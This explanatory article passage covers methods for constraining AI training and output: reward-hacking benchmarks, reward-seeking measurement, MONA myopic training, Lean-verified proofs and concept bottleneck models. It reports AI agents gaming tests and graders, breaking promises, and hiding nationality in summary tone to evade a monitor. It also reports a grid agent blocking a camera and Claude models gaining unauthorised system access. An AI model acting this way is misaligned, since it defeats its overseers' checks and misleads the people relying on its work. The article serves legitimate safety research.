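The models in ImpossibleBench are now old, and some newer ones cheat much less. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker in December that includes a test of reward hacking by agents in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
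|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI companies, but it pays for the public ones itself and controls the findings. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan argues developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 100 independent opportunities and cheated on 0.8% of them, the chance of at least one cheat would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At 4.1%, it would be about 98%.

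These figures depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11%, the lowest of any model, and the next best scored 39%. Grok scored 78% and Gemini 75%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Roughly the same companies' models cheat more on both tests, so comparisons between models are more informative than any single percentage.

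The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they do, although the newer Claude models in their study cheated less than an older one. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found no relation between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and that its researchers attributed differences between models to how developers had trained them. Gray Swan's results fit that explanation better, since some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates.

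### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

A model may cheat rarely because it is trying to do the task, or because it has learned what graders reward and predicts that this grader rewards honesty. Its outputs would be the same in both cases until that prediction changed.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present a way to tell whether a model is reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

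Models can be suspicious of claims that appear in a prompt, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training. They wrote invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one way of building a list in Python, a compact "comprehension", while the company's leadership prefers a longer "for-loop". They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

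grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and leadership doesn't) − (share of comprehensions when leadership wants them and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero if neither party's preference affected the model's code, and negative if the code followed the leadership's preference. The comparison sets the grader against another authority because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for that reason.

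The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

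A good check on the method uses a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat. That version's average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Still, the main result comes from one training run of an older model and does not establish how much reward-seeking remains in a released model after safety training.

This is a harder problem for endpoint constraints than a gap in the tests. Better tests would catch the function that returns the last number. They would not distinguish a model that has learned to write correct code from one that has learned to satisfy the grader, because both write correct code while the tests are good and differ only when the grader is wrong or absent.

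### Judging actions before their results

The alternative is to reward an action because it looks sensible, without waiting to see its results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought made a general case for this in 2022. They worried that systems would game outcome measures, and they also argued that for long tasks such as research or policy advice, evidence about outcomes is difficult or impossible to collect. If somebody can divide such a task into short ones that each make sense separately, people can demonstrate and grade those.

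Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that competition works against their approach. A developer can nearly always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. This happened in both image recognition and language processing. They hoped that an advanced system built from understandable parts could keep those parts understandable by checking that each still has a clear role.

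One early reader asked why the people running the system would add such a check when under pressure to improve its results. This reader thought cost was a better reason for optimism, since the maker of a robotic arm can buy a general vision network more cheaply than it can train a whole system from scratch. Another reader doubted that a system with thousands of separate parts would be easy to understand, and suggested using scarce human attention to define the outcome better. Both objections have some force, and the first has held up, since companies have continued to train agents mostly on results.

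In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to comparisons between process supervision and managing an employee, saying he had never heard of a manager who worked like this. A manager who approves a plan normally still wants the employee to care whether it succeeds, and notices if it doesn't. Under strict process supervision, nothing that happens after the approval affects the reward. One reply was that process supervision resembles marking a mathematics test, where the pupil has to justify the answer. That comparison suits a single finished piece of work, but an agent that acts for days has to keep choosing steps whose value depends on later ones, and the overseer has to supply all the foresight.

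### MONA: removing future rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it at Google DeepMind. The agent is trained to consider only the immediate reward for each action, which includes approval from an overseer who considers the action's later consequences.

The MONA paper divides reward hacking into two kinds. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns a high reward. A multi-step hack requires at least two actions, none of which is enough on its own, such as writing easy tests and then writing code that passes only those tests. MONA targets multi-step hacks, which are harder to detect because the first action can look harmless.

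Let s_i be the situation at step i, a the action the agent takes there, and r_j the reward at step j. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[ γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T ]

where E is the average over what may happen next, T is the last step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead maximises

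r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, the same as r(s_i, a) in the first formula. The approval, r^A, replaces all the rewards from r_{i+1} to r_T. It is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code, as in one of the experiments. A grader checks that each test is correct, but not that the tests cover the problem well. With γ = 1, the rewards might be:

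| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Ordinary objective at step 1 | MONA objective at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests because they make the reward for the code easier to earn. Under MONA, that reward cannot affect how the agent learns to write tests, so trivial tests have no advantage. Training discourages them only if the overseer also gives approval for coverage.

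Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. At step i, an ordinary agent has this incentive over every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has it only over the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by arranging for a later grader to make a mistake.

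Approving each action works only if the approval does not depend on what the action led to. This excludes step labels that come from counting how often a partial solution ends in success, which bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Ordinary process supervision also leaves that incentive in place if training adds up the step rewards over the whole run.

### The three experiments

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

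The first used the two-step programming task above. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem, then wrote code, and was rewarded mainly for the share of those tests the code passed. The researchers prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it much. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. This earned a high measured reward, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both models tried multi-step hacks during training, but only the ordinary one learned to rely on them.

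In the second, the same model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so an agent that used nationality would score higher.

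The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The agent had learned to hide applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. One application came from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent's summary described the same finances much more doubtfully. Across the data, swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but barely changed the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

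Evading the monitor may not fully explain this behavior. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information. This is probably because the model already avoided mentioning nationality before training, and training developed the remaining way to convey it. The hidden code came mainly from the later reward for the loan decision, which MONA does not apply to the summary.

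A variation tested the rule about outcomes by replacing the overseer's judgement with a check on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right loan decision. The agent was still short-sighted, but this form of approval brought hacking back. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy responded to the signal.

The third experiment replaced language models with a simple agent on a grid. The agent had to push a box into a hole for a reward of 1, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step. A camera pointed at the hole ended the run when it detected a box going in. There were two boxes, so an agent could block the camera's view with one, then push both into the hole and earn about 2. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that took more future rewards into account learned to block the camera.

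The researchers also made the overseer less accurate in this setting. The short-sighted agent did the task as intended when approval was accurate. With noisy approval, it did so less consistently and needed to give future rewards some weight to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, a middle range of weights led the agent to do the job without blocking the camera, but a designer would have to find that range without being able to see the hack.

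### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent cannot learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't recognise the early steps as good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder. An overseer grading moves in advance would probably have marked it down. AlphaGo could have learned it only because winning at Go is perfectly defined. Most software work has no perfectly defined reward, so a surprising strategy may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which.

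Designers can trade some safety for performance in two ways. They can let the agent count rewards for a limited number of further steps and use approval for everything after that, or they can change how the overseer decides. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it fits a plan the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer an overseer who estimates how useful the action will be if the agent continues, since evaluating a plan is easier than making one. The overseer can also consult better forecasters, but this is risky. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

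The MONA paper, published in January 2025, advised developers not to use the method on existing systems, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. That advice looks weaker now, because the monitors in ImpossibleBench missed between a third and more than half of the cheating in large projects, and training against a monitor can teach an agent to avoid detection, as it can with written reasoning. But the paper's experiments do not establish that MONA would work for a real coding agent. Its language-model tests had two steps each, while a coding agent may take hundreds, and an overseer would have to judge each step well enough for the agent to make progress.

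### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the agent could still use the second step to write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Nor does MONA prevent a chatbot from flattering a user in one reply. Many of the cheats in ImpossibleBench also fit into one edit to one file, so under MONA the overseer would have to notice them. Smaller steps help because each has less room to hide a hack, but they require more approvals and further limit what the agent can learn from results. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately.

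The method also removes only the incentives that come from the training itself. A model may have learned to cheat in earlier training, or may plan ahead for other reasons. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, similarly argued in 2020 that a model could learn to pursue goals across many steps even if its training rewarded each step separately. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA offers no guarantee against this. They argue that it is still useful because it stops training from rewarding long-term deception that the overseer cannot see.

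### Permissions

An approval given in training is a soft constraint, but a permission enforced while the agent runs can be a hard one. If the operating system refuses all changes to the test files, the agent cannot edit them, regardless of its training. Such a rule can fail if it is configured wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. ITmedia reports that Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape or reach the internet, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can make mistakes, so it is a useful second barrier rather than a hard constraint. Whoever sets the permissions must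 also specify the dangerous actions in advance, which is easy for deleting a file and much harder for writing a misleading function in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

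## Computer-checked proofs: every step must be valid, any route is allowed

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a language with a short list of valid inferences, and a computer rejects any step that is not on the list. This is stricter than a permission, which forbids certain actions and allows all others. The author can still use the inferences in any order and as often as they like, so formal proof is the clearest case of restricting the steps while leaving the process free.

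Mathematicians began to want computer checks when some proofs became too long to referee. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees were only 99% sure that the proof was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took from 2003 to 2014.

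Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and it is now the most widely used tool for this work. Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, so a new proof can start from thousands of checked results. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify everything they rely on.

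### A statement, a proof term and a kernel

In programming, a type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a list. Lean treats each mathematical statement as a type and each proof of it as a value of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. This link between proofs and programs is called the Curry–Howard correspondence (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, The Indian Express). It lets a computer check a proof in much the same way as it checks that a program never adds a number to a list.

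The complete proof, written out in this form, is the proof term. A small program called the kernel checks it. One of the kernel's rules is that if f is a proof of "if A, then B" and a is a proof of A, then f applied to a is a proof of B. Proof terms are long, so authors rarely write them by hand. Instead, they write short instructions called tactics, which a much larger program, the elaborator, expands into a proof term. A bug in the elaborator cannot make an invalid proof pass, because the kernel still checks every inference in the term.

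Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if a is twice some number m, and b is twice some number n, then a + b is twice some number k. The symbol ℕ stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ∃ means "there exists". The two "obtain" lines name m and n. The last line gives m + n as the value of k and verifies it by replacing a with 2m and b with 2n and multiplying out 2(m + n).

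Lean would also accept other versions of this proof. The two "obtain" lines could go in either order, and "omega", a tactic that finds proofs in simple arithmetic, could replace the instructions after the last "by". A longer proof with several detours would pass too. But if the author had given m × n as the value of k, the last line would have to show that 2m + 2n equals 2mn, which is false when m is 1 and n is 3 (8 is not 6). Lean would report an error and would not accept the theorem.

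de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, compares theorem proving to a game, and the comparison fits the step strategy well, since the rules fix the legal moves and leave the play to the player. The argument for trusting the result is the induction used earlier for sorting by swaps. The property P is "everything derived so far follows from the axioms", and each legal inference preserves it. Unlike the people who graded lines of mathematical working, the kernel does not have to judge whether a step is reasonable or useful. It therefore gives no help in finding a proof.

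### Rewarding only accepted proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it is hard to check whether a proof written in ordinary language is correct. If the proof is written in Lean, a program called the kernel can check it. The reward can be 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. This single grade at the end covers every step because the steps are part of the output. In the Mara's pens example, the kernel would reject the first line, 3 × 12 = 34, even though the final answer is right.

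Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of formal statements, which a language model had translated from a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible tactics. Training reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted, which helped AlphaProof find harder ones. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm in training because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can learn from proving or disproving.

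DeepSeek failed to make tree search work on ordinary text. Search is easier in Lean because an invalid tactic fails immediately and a valid one leaves an exact list of what remains to be proved.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each and trained on those before returning to the original. According to Lean's website, Google DeepMind's paper on the system appeared in Nature in November 2025.

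A system whose only output is a Lean proof cannot earn credit for a right answer with unsound reasoning, as models trained on final answers can. But the reward does not constrain the search, so a model can guess, follow false leads and write nonsense in its chain of thought, as long as the proof it submits is valid.

A model can also look for loopholes. A proof may contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step, or assume an extra axiom as strong as the theorem itself. A model that can edit the theorem's statement can replace it with an easier one. On November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any result "checked in Lean".

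### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The points where the function is zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge had chosen the approach, but he wrote in the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

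There was no paper to referee. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and explained that a machine-written draft in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which answers Buzzard's four questions:

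| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

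The last question matters because Lean, like other software, has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers used here, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof term, so malicious code in the Lean files could not have interfered.

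Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran many of these checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The checking was quick for a proof of this size. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche took just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of an error at approximately zero.

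### The same theorem in 76,000 lines

IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes a later volunteer effort to shorten the proof by using automatic tools to delete everything the final theorems did not need. The tools could remove only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled. The volunteers found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest develops the mathematics that argument relies on, including established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

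Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. They replaced each definition with its full contents, which turned the proof into one long chain of reasoning and exposed repetitions that had been spread across many files. They simplified the chain, then packed it back into definitions. Some parts needed new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one.

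The kernel checks both proofs in the same way. They reach the same theorem by the same kinds of inference, though one is about 230 times as long as the other. A constraint on steps allows this much variation, which a script could not. Anyone who wants a shorter or more elegant proof has to work on that separately, once a proof exists.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Only some of the work had been checked. About 42% of the main results had Lean code, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without Lean code might contain errors.

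A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken the central argument of one, and that the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Neither Infobae nor Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. They probably had none for the faulty argument, because the kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. It would also have stopped the error from reaching the other two, since a Lean proof that builds on another theorem compiles only if that theorem does.

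Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he worried about the ones without Lean proofs, which were the majority. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified ones first. OpenAI had come closer to that in August, when it released ten results, each with a Lean certificate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

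A paper can contain an error that its accompanying Lean code does not. In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean's kernel checks only the code, so a reader who learns the argument from the paper has to check it separately.

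### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It has no information about what the author meant by that statement. Suppose somebody wants to formalise the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. They write:

for every N in ℕ, there is a prime p such that p + 2 is prime and p − N ≥ 0

In ordinary arithmetic, the last condition means that p is at least N, so the statement correctly requires twin primes beyond any limit. But in Lean, subtraction in ℕ stops at zero, so 3 − 100 is 0 and the condition always holds. Then p = 3 works for every N, because 3 and 5 are both prime. The kernel would accept this one-line proof, even though it establishes nothing about large primes.

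The rule that subtraction stops at zero exists because every function in Lean must return a value for every input. The zeta function has no value at 1, for example, so Mathlib assigns it one by convention. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis accordingly leaves that point out:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

People who don't know these conventions can easily make mistakes. On Lean Zulip, the forum for Lean users, an amateur who had posted a supposed formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis admitted that they had not fully understood how Lean handles such restrictions. In another discussion there (2026), Tomas Skrivan examined the formal statement behind a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and thought it was wrong. Skrivan pointed out that T, apparently the time until which a solution lasts, was a real number and therefore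 finite. The prize problem concerns solutions that stay smooth forever. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so a statement that requires only that would be far easier to prove.

The Riemann hypothesis was in a better position because other people had written the formal statement before there was a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding it and the theory it depends on to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. An author who writes both the statement and the proof may be tempted, perhaps without noticing, to choose a statement that suits the proof. Sutherland also checked whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A formal statement that is accidentally too weak is likely to fail this test.

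Experts can still disagree about whether a formal statement is the right one. In October, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Proving this is the first half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and accepted it.

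In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit objects that the theorem is weaker than the problem requires. The official description excludes proofs that show that a sequence of approximations has some limit without establishing certain properties of that limit. Woit argues that OpenAI's theorem falls under this exclusion. The objection is serious because the exclusion is explicit, but it does not affect the proof's validity. Woit and the committee could agree on every line of the Lean code and still disagree about whether the theorem solves the problem.

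### Valid proofs that nobody understands

The Yang–Mills committee wrote that it did not claim to fully understand the proof it had accepted, which runs to 1,147 pages in ordinary language and about a million lines in Lean. Alpöge is not an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out, and warned in a footnote that the published account of them "might make zero sense". Only one of the original 175,187 files contained comments. Sernau's team also released a longer version of its proof, with about 300,000 lines of code and notes for human readers, but no mathematician had read it through when it appeared.

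Checking a proof without fully understanding it is older than AI proofs. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who still had doubts about one of his own theorems, challenged Lean users to check it. De Moura recounts that a team led by Johan Commelin verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said Lean had helped people find their way through the argument.

The difference matters because mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. Most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that they will spend months studying the proof for insight into why it works. Training on accepted proofs optimises for solving problems, which the mathematician Terence Tao argued in an October lecture is only a means to broader ends. He also argued that blindly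 optimising for it now harms mathematics, The Indian Express reports.

A formal proof may still be a good starting point for an explanation, since whoever writes the explanation knows that every step of the proof is sound. Woit notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write accounts of the proof from it.

### Beyond mathematics

A kernel can check proofs in a subject only after somebody has defined the subject's objects exactly. Even in mathematics, large areas lacked such definitions until recently. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields, into about 16 million lines of Lean. An Axiom Math employee said algebraic geometry had previously been a "huge black hole"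 in formal mathematics. Subjects such as medicine and law have no agreed axioms from which a computer could derive a diagnosis or a fair sentence.

Software is the main exception, because a program already has an exact meaning. An engineer can write a specification, a precise statement of the conditions the output must satisfy for given inputs, and prove that the program meets it for every input, including those nobody thought to test.

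de Moura gives the example of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. An AI model translated it into Lean and proved that, for any data smaller than about a gigabyte and at every compression level,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem rules out any loss of data within that limit, but it does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the equation. The theorem does not cover speed, or what happens when the program receives a damaged file that its own compressor did not produce. The model's translation also passed zlib's test suite, which guards against some of these failures, but only on the inputs it contains.

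Sometimes the proof is about a simplified copy of the program. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to prove security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for specifying who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. Matching results are evidence, but not proof, that the code customers use has the same properties as the model.

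A specification can also be much narrower than "this program is secure". Suppose engineers prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it runs one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time. This would be valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But the proof would not cover larger inputs, or errors that arise when several threads use the same memory. A function that never crashes can also return the wrong number, and a proof will rule that out only if somebody has specified the right one.

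## Medical image classifiers: requiring named concepts between image and diagnosis

Doctors agree on many of the findings that lead to a diagnosis. A radiologist grading knee arthritis looks for signs such as a narrowed joint space and bone spurs, then bases the grade on them. A concept bottleneck model has to work in the same order. One part of the network predicts findings that people named in advance, called concepts, and another predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone.

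Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave this older idea its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They resized one layer of an ordinary image network to hold one number per concept, and trained that layer to match concept labels that people supplied.

### Two functions and three ways to train them

The model's prediction is

y = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into a diagnosis. Each training example consists of an image x_i, its true concepts c_i and its true diagnosis y_i. Let L_C measure the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

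- **Independent:** g minimises Σ L_C(g(x_i), c_i), and f separately minimises Σ L_Y(f(c_i), y_i), so f learns from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g trains as before, then f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i), so f learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint:** f and g together minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ L_C(g(x_i), c_i)], where λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is 0, this is an ordinary end-to-end network.

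The design combines a hard constraint with a soft one. The diagnosis can depend only on the k numbers, because f receives nothing else. But only the training penalty L_C encourages each number to represent the concept it is labeled with. The model also always computes the concepts before the diagnosis.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model scores joint narrowing and bone spurs from 0 to 3, and f computes the arthritis grade as

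grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

For one X-ray, the model scores both concepts 2, so the grade is 2. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The function f then recomputes the grade as 1.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on a grade from 0 to 3.

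| Model | Knee grade error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Requiring concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, and the sequential model matched the end-to-end model with about a quarter of the training data. The requirement lowered accuracy on the bird images, though joint training recovered most of the loss.

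To simulate corrections, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two concepts cut the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most when all ten were corrected, probably because its f had learned from true concepts. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small λ. No radiologist took part, and the simulation assumed that every correction was right.

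In another test, each bird species appeared against one kind of background during training, and the researchers then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end model misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so that concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor clue to it. Koh and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

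### How a concept score can carry the answer

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses cats and dogs to explain leakage. Both animals have fur and a tail, so those two concepts can't distinguish them. But a network might score fur 0.95 and tail 0.90 for a cat, and fur 0.90 and tail 0.95 for a dog. The scores correctly indicate that both concepts are present in both animals, but f can identify the animal by checking which score is higher. The network formally meets the requirement to use named concepts, but its scores also carry information that the names don't describe. The loan agent that hid nationality in the tone of its summaries did something similar, and written reasoning can also stop reflecting the computation behind it.

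*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) draws on the distinction between sufficient and minimal representations. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The penalty L_C encourages only sufficiency.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by giving knee models a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. One finding doesn't contain that much information about the grade, so the joint models' concept scores must have carried extra information. Sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those from the true concepts,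 which suggested that training g without the diagnosis would prevent leakage.

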